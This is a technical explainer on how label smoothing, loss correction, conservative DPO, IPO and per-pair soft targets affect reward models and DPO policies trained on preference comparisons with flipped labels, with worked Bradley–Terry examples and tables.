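# Label smoothing and loss correction for reward models trained on noisy comparisons

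## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what a wrong label does

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, most commonly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model generates responses to many prompts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model learns from comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The annotator may be a person or, in many popular datasets now, another language model (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some of the marks are wrong, and researchers have proposed several changes to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes)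 to limit the effect of these errors. Label smoothing treats every mark as less than certain, while loss correction builds in an estimate of how often the marks are wrong.

The approach took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors chose which of two clips, each a second or two long, showed the better behaviour, because in some domains people found comparing easier than scoring. OpenAI researchers later applied the method to text, with summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses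 in it.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the plain loss

To learn from a pair, the network needs a rule that turns two rewards into a prediction about the annotator's choice. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write Δ, the margin, for the reward of the response marked as better minus the reward of the other. The predicted probability of that mark is

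σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the margin.

Training then makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimizing the plain loss, −log σ(Δ), or equivalently log(1 + exp(−Δ)). The slope of this loss with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative for every finite margin, so each label pushes the preferred response's reward up relative to the other's. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gives to the opposite label. It is 0.5 when the model gives both responses the same reward, 0.1 when the model's ordering matches the label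 with a margin of 2.2, and 0.9 when the ordering is reversed by the same amount.

Now suppose that many annotators label one pair, A and B, and a share p of them prefers A. Labels for A have margin Δ and labels for B have margin −Δ, so the slope of the average loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The slope is zero when σ(Δ) = p, that is, at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for p = 0.9. Conflicting labels therefore keep the margin at a finite value that depends on the share of annotators who prefer A.

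Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that in real datasets, a given response is typically compared with another only once. The network therefore has to average labels across similar pairs, and how well that works depends on the network as much as on the loss.

### What the reward is for

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model being trained (the policy) maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that maximizes reward without a penalty ends up producing bad responses that score well. The exact solution is a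 policy that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model and r is the reward. Relative to the reference model, the odds of one response over another change by a factor of exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards, so the policy depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order.

Best-of-n draws n responses from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward, with no further training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used values of n up to 512. Any transformation of the reward that preserves the order of the responses leaves the selected response unchanged.

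Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparison pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so the plain loss can be written in terms of the policy, with the log-ratio term as an implicit reward. Because the policy is trained on the labels themselves, a wrong label affects it directly.

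### Graded preference and flips

People use the word "noise" for two different things in this setting. One is graded preference, which the Bradley–Terry model already represents. For a pair with p = 0.9, one honest, careful annotator in ten prefers the less popular response, and that label is correct. The model needs these minority votes to learn that the margin should be 2.20 and not 10. Sun and colleagues show that choices across the population follow σ(Δ) exactly if each annotator has a personal bias for or against each response and then picks deterministically, and the difference between two such biases has a logistic distribution.

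Many labels can look wrong even when none have been flipped, because the Bradley–Terry model gives the response with the lower reward some chance of being preferred. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored responses with a large reward model, treated those scores as the true rewards, and drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. They flipped no labels, but 33.6% favored the response with the lower true reward.

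A flip is a recorded preference that is the reverse of the one that should have been recorded, for example because the annotator clicked the wrong button or misread a response. The chance of such an error does not shrink to zero when one response is far better than the other, so in 2017 Christiano and colleagues departed from the Bradley–Terry model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Half of all random answers are right by chance, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The 10% figure was apparently a judgement call, since *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which fits the same constant from data, notes that Christiano and colleagues do not explain it.

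The usual formal version is the uniform-flip model. An honest label comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and then with probability ε, whatever the prompt and the responses, the label gets reversed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, includes both steps in its simulated teachers, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their theory on the same model with ε below one half. A recorded label favours A either because an honest label for A survived or because an honest label for B was flipped, so the noisy preference probability is

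q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Suppose A is preferred with probability p = 0.9 and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2. Out of 100 labels, about 80 are not flipped, and these split 72 to 8 in favour of A. The 20 flipped labels split 2 to 18, so A gets 74 labels in total and q = 0.74. The best-fitting margin falls from 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Under the plain loss, at a margin of 2.20, each of the 74 labels for A pushes the margin up with a force of 0.1 and each of the 26 labels for B pushes it down with a force of 0.9, so the margin shrinks until the total forces balance at 1.05. The margin keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half, because q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

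Wrong labels shrink the margin most for strong preferences. At a flip rate of 0.2, q stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so the margin cannot exceed 1.39, however obvious the choice.

| Clean preference p | Noisy preference q | Clean margin | Margin after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flips also make the shrunken margins inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20 in the clean rewards, then A beats C by 4.39. After flips, the best-fitting margins for these pairs are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, but the third would have to be 2.09 for each response to have a single reward. The model cannot match all three margins, so flips do somewhat more than rescale the rewards. If ε is known, the formula for q can be inverted, which is the idea behind the loss corrections.

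Recovering the true average preference is easier than identifying which labels were flipped. In the example, 18 of the 26 votes for B are flips and 8 are honest, but there is no way to tell them apart from the labels alone. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error rate. Even someone who knew the true rewards and started with a 50% prior that a given label was flipped would misjudge it with probability 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)), where Δ is the true margin. This probability is 10% for a pair with p = 0.9 and nearly 50% for a close pair.

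### Memorized labels

The margin of 1.05 depends on having enough labels for the votes to balance. A pair with one label has no opposing votes. The plain loss on that pair alone keeps falling as the margin grows and reaches zero only at infinity, and a large network has the capacity to fit individual pairs. If the network does fit the pair, a flipped label produces a confident margin in the wrong direction rather than just reducing a correct one, and what the network learned to fit that pair can also affect its margins on other pairs.

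Flipped labels are especially influential because of how the gradient depends on the margin. Once training has brought a pair to its correct margin of 2.20, a correct label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.1 with respect to the margin, while a flipped label produces one of 0.9. For an easier pair with a margin of 4.60, the magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.99. So as the network learns the true order better, a larger share of the remaining gradient comes from labels that contradict it. Some of these labels are honest minority votes, and the rest are mistakes.

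Practitioners have mainly guarded against overfitting by stopping training early. According to Lambert, they most commonly train for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all comparisons together, each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted even within one epoch. The team instead processed all pairs from a prompt as a single batch element.

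The evidence on how much reward models memorize wrong labels is mixed. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, shuffling the order each time. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average margin across the ten models was still negative after training, so on average the models had not fit those labels. But when the team trained on only the tenth of the data with the largest margins, where the labels were mostly right, the model overfit: training loss dropped quickly towards zero while loss on held-out pairs rose. For DPO, Luo and colleagues report that quality falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows.

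### Why annotator disagreement is not a flip rate

It would help to know ε for real data, and people usually estimate it from how often annotators agree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the labelers in the summarization work 72%. These rates do not establish that about 30% of labels are flipped.

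Two annotators who label a pair independently, each choosing A with probability q, agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the running example that is 62%, and it would be only 82% without any flips. An agreement rate of 73% could result from no flips at all if every pair had p = 0.84, or from a flip rate of 0.16 if all careful annotators preferred the same response in each pair. Under the uniform-flip model, 0.16 is the highest flip rate consistent with 73% agreement, because graded preference can only add disagreement.

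But annotators' mistakes may not be independent. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. If two people both prefer a response because of its broken link, they agree but are both wrong, so an error rate estimated from agreement can be too low as well as too high.

Much of the disagreement also comes from causes other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labeled datasets into ten categories and traced most cases to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when asked about each separately, but only 62% when asked for one overall preference. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found 70% agreement on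 helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

Some of the disagreement looks like unreliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time, which differences in taste between people cannot explain. The sample is small, and consistency was low where the original verdict had been "slightly better", so close calls probably account for much of the inconsistency. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and about 95% after discussing the comparisons. The discussion may have exposed oversights, or it may just have led people to adopt a shared view.

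Any change to the loss therefore has to work with a flip rate that is at best a guess, and it raises two separate questions. The first is about bias. With unlimited data, does minimizing the loss give the clean margin of 2.20, the noisy margin of 1.05, or some other value? The second is about memorization. When a large network is trained on one label per pair, does the loss keep a single wrong label from making the model score the worse response higher?

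## Label smoothing and capped margins

For a pair with a single label, the plain loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Label smoothing gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin by treating each label as, say, 90% certain instead of 100%.

### The smoothed loss and its target margin

The smoothing weight α is the share of the target that moves from the response marked as better to the other one. With α = 0.1, the soft target is 0.9 for the marked response and 0.1 for the other. The smoothed loss weights the plain loss for the recorded label and the plain loss for the opposite label accordingly:

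L_α(Δ) = (1 − α) log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + α log(1 + exp(Δ)).

Since log(1 + exp(Δ)) = Δ + log(1 + exp(−Δ)), the two logarithms combine and leave

L_α(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + αΔ.

Smoothing therefore adds a linear penalty on the margin to the plain loss. The penalty increases by α for each extra unit of margin, however large the margin already is. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive the same identity for another kind of reward model, a language model that reads both responses and outputs "A" or "B". Here Δ is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two letters, and they describe the extra term as a regularizer on the Bradley–Terry loss.

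The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − α), which is the slope of the plain loss plus α. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals 1 − α, so the target margin is

Δ* = log((1 − α) / α).

The target margin is 4.60 for α = 0.01, 2.20 for α = 0.1 and 1.39 for α = 0.2. Below the target, the loss pushes the two rewards apart. Above it, the slope changes sign and the loss pulls them back together, but only weakly, because the slope there never exceeds α, while below the target its size can approach 1 − α. The minimum loss, reached at the target, is 0.33 for α = 0.1 and 0.50 for α = 0.2 rather than zero, so loss curves from runs with different smoothing weights are not comparable.

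The target margin limits the error from memorizing a flipped label. If a pair's only label is flipped and the network fits it, the worse response's reward rises to 2.20 above the better one's with α = 0.1, whereas without smoothing the gap would grow without limit. The model still ranks the pair incorrectly and gives the worse response a 90% chance of being the better one.

### How hard a flipped label pulls

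Label smoothing only slightly reduces the influence of wrong labels on training, despite its reputation as a defence against them. In the running example, once training has reached the correct margin of 2.20, a flipped label pushes the margin in the wrong direction with a gradient of magnitude 0.9 under the plain loss, 0.8 with α = 0.1 and 0.7 with α = 0.2. For an easier pair with a margin of 4.60, the magnitudes are 0.99, 0.89 and 0.79. As the margin grows, the magnitude for a flipped label approaches 1 − α.

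Chowdhury and colleagues state as a lemma for DPO that smoothing subtracts the same constant from every pair's gradient weight. When the model already ranks a pair correctly and with confidence, a correct label has much less weight than a wrong one, so the subtraction removes a larger fraction of it. At a margin of 2.20, for example, a correct label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.1. Smoothing with α = 0.1 cancels that push, and with α = 0.2 the correct label pulls the margin down with a weight of 0.1. On such pairs, smoothing therefore raises the share of the gradient that comes from labels contradicting the model.

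*When Distance Distracts* (2025) uses label smoothing as a baseline for reward models and describes it as shrinking the gradient uniformly across all pairs. That is accurate for pairs below the target margin, but above it the gradient changes sign. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the uniformity as a weakness and estimates a separate flip probability for each pair.

### Smoothing adds to the bias

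When a pair has many labels, or when the network averages labels over similar pairs, the question is where the average loss has its minimum. Suppose a share q of the recorded labels favors A. Each label for A contributes a slope of σ(Δ) − (1 − α), and each label for B contributes σ(Δ) − α. The average slope is zero when

σ(Δ) = (1 − α)q + α(1 − q) = q + α − 2αq.

In the running example, the flips had already reduced the fitted probability to 0.74. Smoothing with α = 0.2 lowers it further, to 0.644, and reduces the margin from 1.05 to 0.59.

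| Smoothing weight α | Target margin for a single label | Pull of a flipped label at a true margin of 2.20 | Fitted margin in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | none | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, obtain the same expression for the fitted probability. This expression is also the formula for the noisy preference probability, with α in place of ε, so on average smoothing has the same effect as flipping additional labels at random. Smoothing with α = 0.2 on data with a flip rate of 0.2 gives the same fitted margins as the plain loss would on data with a flip rate of 0.32. Setting α to the suspected flip rate therefore compounds the effect of the flips instead of cancelling it. Undoing the flips would take a negative smoothing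 weight, which one of the corrections for a known flip rate uses.

Smoothing multiplies the fitted probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2α, so the probability stays on the correct side of one half as long as α is below one half. A model that could fit every pair separately would therefore rank every pair the same way with or without smoothing.

Huang and colleagues give an argument for accepting some bias. The gradient from one label is a noisy estimate of the gradient that the true preference probability would give, and smoothing makes it less variable. Under the plain loss, the slopes for a label of A and a label of B on the same pair differ by 1. Under smoothing they differ by 1 − 2α, which multiplies the variance of the slope by (1 − 2α)², or 0.64 for α = 0.1. At α = 0.5 both labels give the same gradient, so the variance is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

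This gain is smaller than it looks, because when the margin is near zero, the average slope and its standard deviation both shrink by the factor 1 − 2α, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Early in training, smoothing therefore acts much like a lower learning rate. The two differ only once margins grow large enough for the penalty αΔ to be comparable to the plain loss, so any benefit of smoothing must come mainly from capping the margins.

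### From image classification to conservative DPO

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing for image classification in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2016). They trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and spread a tenth of each target's probability evenly over all of them. In *When does label smoothing help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that smoothing also improved calibration, but that distilling smoothed networks into other networks gave worse results.

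Neither paper was mainly about wrong labels, but Lukasik and colleagues studied them in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020). In their experiments, smoothing competed well with explicit loss-correction methods, even though it is equivalent to injecting symmetric noise into the labels and so might seem to make the problem worse. They attributed this to its regularizing effect. The result may not carry over fully to reward models, because the size of the margin affects the policy in RLHF, whereas an image classifier can be underconfident and still work as long as it ranks the right class first.

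Wang, Gan and colleagues write that label smoothing had generally not helped large language models much, and they cite a 2024 experiment in which it made them worse in some cases. However, they found it useful for their own reward model.

In 2023, Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied label smoothing to preference learning in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. Mitchell assumed that a small share of the labels were flipped and used the smoothed loss for DPO, with α set to the assumed flip rate. The method is known as conservative DPO, or cDPO. Its loss is the formula above, with Δ as the difference in implicit reward. Chowdhury and colleagues note that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* uses the same loss to train a separate reward model.

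Papers define the smoothing weight differently, which changes the cap. Szegedy and colleagues spread the weight over all classes, including the correct one, so with two options a weight of 0.1 moves only 0.05 of the target probability to the other response, and the target margin is 2.94. In cDPO and *GRAM*, the whole 0.1 moves, and the target margin is 2.20.

### A bound on the noisy likelihood

If labels really are flipped at a known rate ε, the standard statistical approach is to work out the probability of each recorded label and maximize it. With σ(Δ) in place of p in the formula for q, that probability is (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ). The corresponding loss is

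−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

Conservative DPO uses a different quantity. The logarithm is a concave function, and Jensen's inequality says that for such a function, the value at a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the values. Therefore

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

The right-hand side is the smoothed loss with α = ε. Chowdhury and colleagues use this step to connect cDPO to the noise model, and *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats it.

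Minimizing an upper bound is useful when the bound is close to the quantity of interest, but the smoothed loss is close to the noisy-likelihood loss only for small margins. With ε = 0.2, both losses are 0.69 at a margin of zero. At a margin of 2.20, the noisy-likelihood loss is 0.30 and the smoothed loss is 0.54. For still larger margins, the noisy-likelihood loss levels off at 0.22, while the smoothed loss grows without limit. Given enough labels for the running example, the noisy-likelihood loss is therefore smallest at the clean margin of 2.20, while the smoothed loss is smallest at 0.59.

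Chowdhury and colleagues criticize both losses as biased, because neither averages out to the plain loss on clean labels. This requirement is stricter than recovering the right margin. The noisy likelihood does recover the right margin when ε is correct, but the smoothed loss does not. The smoothed loss is conservative in that it discourages large margins, but the derivation gives no reason to think it removes the effect of the flipped labels.

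The two approaches are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the smoothed loss "robust DPO", which is the name of Chowdhury and colleagues' method. That method's loss makes margins larger by subtracting the term for the opposite label, which the smoothed loss adds.

### IPO and its squared loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the other method in Mitchell's title, reaches a finite margin without assuming anything about wrong labels. It addresses a problem that DPO has when all the labels for a pair agree. If they all favor A, the plain DPO loss has its minimum at an infinite margin for every value of the KL coefficient β, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy near the reference model on that pair. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, near-deterministic preferences effectively weaken the KL regularization.

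IPO replaces the logistic curve with a parabola. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, the loss is

(Δ − ½)²,

where Δ is again β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The target margin is ½. In terms of the policy, the log-ratios should differ by 1/(2β), so a larger β now does keep the policy closer to the reference model. Conservative DPO restores the influence of β in a similar way, with a target difference of log((1 − α)/α)/β.

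The caps can differ greatly in practice. At β = 0.1, a common default, IPO stops when the odds of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, have risen by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. Conservative DPO with α = 0.1 allows a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Such large factors are less strange than they sound, because these odds refer to whole responses, which may be hundreds of tokens long. Still, the usual smoothing weights cap the policy loosely, and smoothing would need α = 0.38 to match IPO's target margin.

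The slopes also differ in shape. The slope of the squared loss is 2Δ − 1, which is a straight line.

| Margin of the recorded label | Plain loss | Smoothed loss, α = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | −0.99 | −0.89 | −10.2 |
| −2.20 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −5.4 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 2.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 8.2 |

The pattern within each column matters more than its overall scale, which a change in the learning rate can offset. A model trained with IPO seldom reaches margins like 2.20, because the squared loss pulls strongly back towards ½, so it is fairer to compare flipped labels on pairs that sit at each loss's own target margin. There, a flipped label pulls exactly twice as hard as a label on a pair with a margin of zero, both for IPO and for smoothing with any α below one half. At larger margins, the pull of a wrong label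 levels off at 1 − α under smoothing, but under IPO it keeps growing in proportion to the disagreement, so a flipped label can dominate an update when the model strongly favours the correct order. With many labels per pair, the squared loss has its minimum at q − ½, so flips shrink all its margins by the same factor, which is not true of the logistic losses.

Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO and IPO in a family they call generalized preference optimization. Each member applies a convex function to the margin, and the function's shape determines how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference model. The smoothed loss also fits, because adding a linear term to a convex function leaves it convex. Another member is SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − Δ). Its gradient is constant up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond that, so unlike smoothing and IPO, it does not reduce larger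 margins.

### Choosing the smoothing weight

Standard training software applies no label smoothing by default. The label_smoothing parameter defaults to 0.0 in both *DPOLoss*, part of PyTorch's torchtune library, and *DPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's TRL library.

The meaning of the label_smoothing parameter depends on the loss. According to an earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, setting it to a value between 0.0 and 0.5 turned on cDPO. The 2026 version describes the parameter only for two other losses, one of which is robust DPO, with a suggested value of 0.1. By Chowdhury and colleagues' lemma, a value of 0.1 lowers the weight on every gradient by 0.1 in cDPO and raises it by 0.125 in robust DPO. Someone who copies the value from one configuration to another can therefore get the opposite of the intended effect.

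Researchers who use smoothing often set it to 0.1. Wang, Gan and colleagues chose this value for *GRAM* after testing other settings, and Chowdhury and colleagues used it for cDPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Huang and colleagues note that the value is often chosen heuristically. Annotator agreement does little to narrow the choice, since 73% agreement is compatible with flip rates from 0 to 0.16, which correspond to target margins from infinity down to 1.66.

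Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning the flip rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the results on held-out pairs. But the held-out labels also contain flips. In the running example, a model that has averaged its labels well predicts 0.74, which is also the prediction with the lowest plain loss on new labels from the same annotators, so any smoothing would raise that loss. Cross-validation on the plain loss will therefore select a positive α only if the model is overconfident without smoothing, and the selected value depends more on how much the model overfits than on how many labels are wrong.

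Label smoothing also uses the same weight α for every pair, although the best weight depends on how close the comparison is. Huang and colleagues calculate the α that minimizes the mean squared error between the gradient from one label and the gradient from the true preference probability p. This α is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 for a close call with p = 0.6, 0.18 for the running example and 0.02 for a pair with p = 0.99.

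## Soft targets set pair by pair

Label smoothing with a single α sets the same target margin for every pair. With α = 0.1, the target is 2.20, which is correct for a pair with p = 0.9. It is too low for a clear case with p = 0.99, where the correct margin is 4.60, and too high for a close call with p = 0.6, where the correct margin is 0.41.

The obvious remedy is to give each pair its own soft target t, an estimate of the probability that people prefer response A to response B. With Δ as A's reward minus B's, the loss becomes

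L_t(Δ) = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ).

The loss has slope σ(Δ) − t, which is zero at the target margin Δ = log(t/(1 − t)). This margin is correct if t is accurate, but the hard part is finding a good t. Uniform smoothing adds a bias because its target depends on which response the recorded label favors, whereas t is fixed for each pair.

### Annotator votes and graded ratings

When several annotators label the same pair, t can be the share of them who chose A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that standard practice is to keep only the majority label. In the running example, a large panel would almost always favor A, and the plain loss would then push the margin up without limit. Using the vote share of 0.74 as t instead gives a margin of 1.05. This does not undo the flips, because the vote share estimates q, not p.

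Vote shares also add nothing to a dataset that keeps every vote, because the average plain loss over 74 votes for A and 26 for B is exactly L_t with t = 0.74. Real panels are small, so the vote share is often just a hard label. With three annotators and q = 0.74, this happens 42% of the time, when all three agree.

Keeping each annotator's vote may not be enough to get the reward margins right. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label as a separate example, and the reward gaps were about the same for pairs with split votes as for pairs on which annotators agreed. Perhaps the models could not predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

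A small margin is ambiguous too, since it can mean that everyone finds two responses about equally good or that each response has committed supporters. Fang and colleagues separate these cases with a model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response's reward. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same factor does not change the predictions. The researchers therefore add two coarse labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. They report better reward models and better policies on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. However, the coarse labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so some of the gain may come from that extra supervision.

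In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Their ensembles match vote shares better than the best possible single deterministic reward. But the comparison uses only how each reward ranks the responses, so a single reward can predict only 0 or 1 for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares would be a harder baseline to beat.

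Some datasets record how much better the chosen response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme that turns four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", into targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to target margins of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They object that such numbers are arbitrary and propose learning the reward differences that match each grade from the data.

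The team trained three base models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Learned thresholds beat the hand-set soft targets on the RewardBench average in five of the six cases, for example by 0.843 to 0.722 with Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2. The comparison also included two other hand-tuned schemes, one that demands a larger margin for stronger preferences and one that gives them more weight. Soft targets did worse than both in four cases and better than both in the other two, but the margins from soft targets tracked the strength of preference best of the three. After the team fitted thresholds to each finished Llama model, predictions for held-out HelpSteer2 pairs were off from the annotator's grade by an average of 1.7 levels with soft targets, 2.2 with added margins and 2.7 with weighting. Learning the thresholds during training reduced the error to 1.1.

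### Probabilities from an AI judge

An AI judge can supply a probability for every pair without a panel. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) asked a language model which of two responses was less harmful according to a written principle. They rescaled the probabilities it gave to the answers "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to one and used them as targets for the reward model. These soft targets worked much better than hard labels, and the team suspected this was because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

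When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it usually named a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100% and poorly calibrated. Clamping them to 20–80% helped slightly. Clamping them to 40–60% helped more, and the team used that range for its main results. Without clamping, the trained policy gave more extreme responses.

A range of 40–60% caps the target margin at 0.41. Since most of the probabilities started near 0 or 1, nearly every target must have been clamped to 0.4 or 0.6. This is uniform smoothing with α = 0.4, which keeps the judge's choices but discards its confidence. The same reward model also learned helpfulness from human labels, so clamping probably made harmlessness count for less relative to helpfulness. That alone could make responses less extreme. Bai and colleagues describe the improvements only qualitatively, so it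 is hard to tell how much came from better calibration.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a similar method with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Judge models, especially small ones, often favour whichever response comes first, so the team asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained the reward model on the averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and describe this as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence for AI labels, but it does not isolate the effect of soft targets, because the AI and human labels differed in both source and softness.

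Averaging over both orders can also hide a judge's position bias. A judge that gives 95% to the first response in either order produces a target of 0.5, as does one that finds the responses equally good. *Who can we trust?* (2026) says that when a judge's probabilities for a pair in its two orders don't add up to one, they need debiasing before being used to fit Bradley–Terry scores.

### Confidence-aware label smoothing

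Huang and colleagues keep the recorded label but let α vary with how uncertain it is. Their optimum of α = 2p(1 − p) balances the bias that smoothing adds to the gradient against the variance it removes. Measured against the slope for the true preference, σ(Δ) − p, one label's slope has an expected squared error of

p(1 − α − p)² + (1 − p)(α − p)² = α²(1 − 2p)² + (1 − 2α)²p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is squared bias, which grows with α, and the second is variance, which shrinks. For p = 0.9, the optimal α of 0.18 reduces the error from 0.090 to 0.058.

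The calculation is for a single label. Averaging many labels reduces the variance but does not change the bias, so the best α falls quickly. For an average of 32 independent labels on the pair, the best α would be below 0.01. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is difficult to extend to larger batches.

Their algorithm, confidence-aware label smoothing (CALS), targets a different value, α = min(p, 1 − p), which minimizes the chance that one label's gradient differs at all from the true one. With p = 0.9, this gives α = 0.1. The fitted probability settles at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, for a margin of 1.52 instead of 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the algorithm uses q = 0.74 in place of p, and the fitted probability settles at 0.62, for a margin of 0.47. This is less than half the margin the plain loss gives on the same labels, so CALS changes the margin in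 the opposite direction from a correction for flips.

Since p is unknown, CALS estimates α from the model's own record during training:

1. It sorts pairs into bins by how confident the model is, whichever response the model favours.
2. In each bin, it counts how often the recorded label contradicts the model.
3. It sets the bin's α to that fraction, blended with a starting value that counts as a chosen number of earlier observations.

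Suppose a bin starts at α = 0.1 with a weight of 100 observations, and 234 of the next 900 labels differ from the model's predictions. The new α is (10 + 234)/1,000 = 0.244. The update takes almost no extra compute, because training already produces the predictions. But all pairs in a bin share one α, so the method cannot distinguish a hard pair from an easy pair with a flipped label. The method would also fare badly if the model memorized its labels, because its predictions would then rarely differ from them, and α would shrink just when smoothing was most needed.

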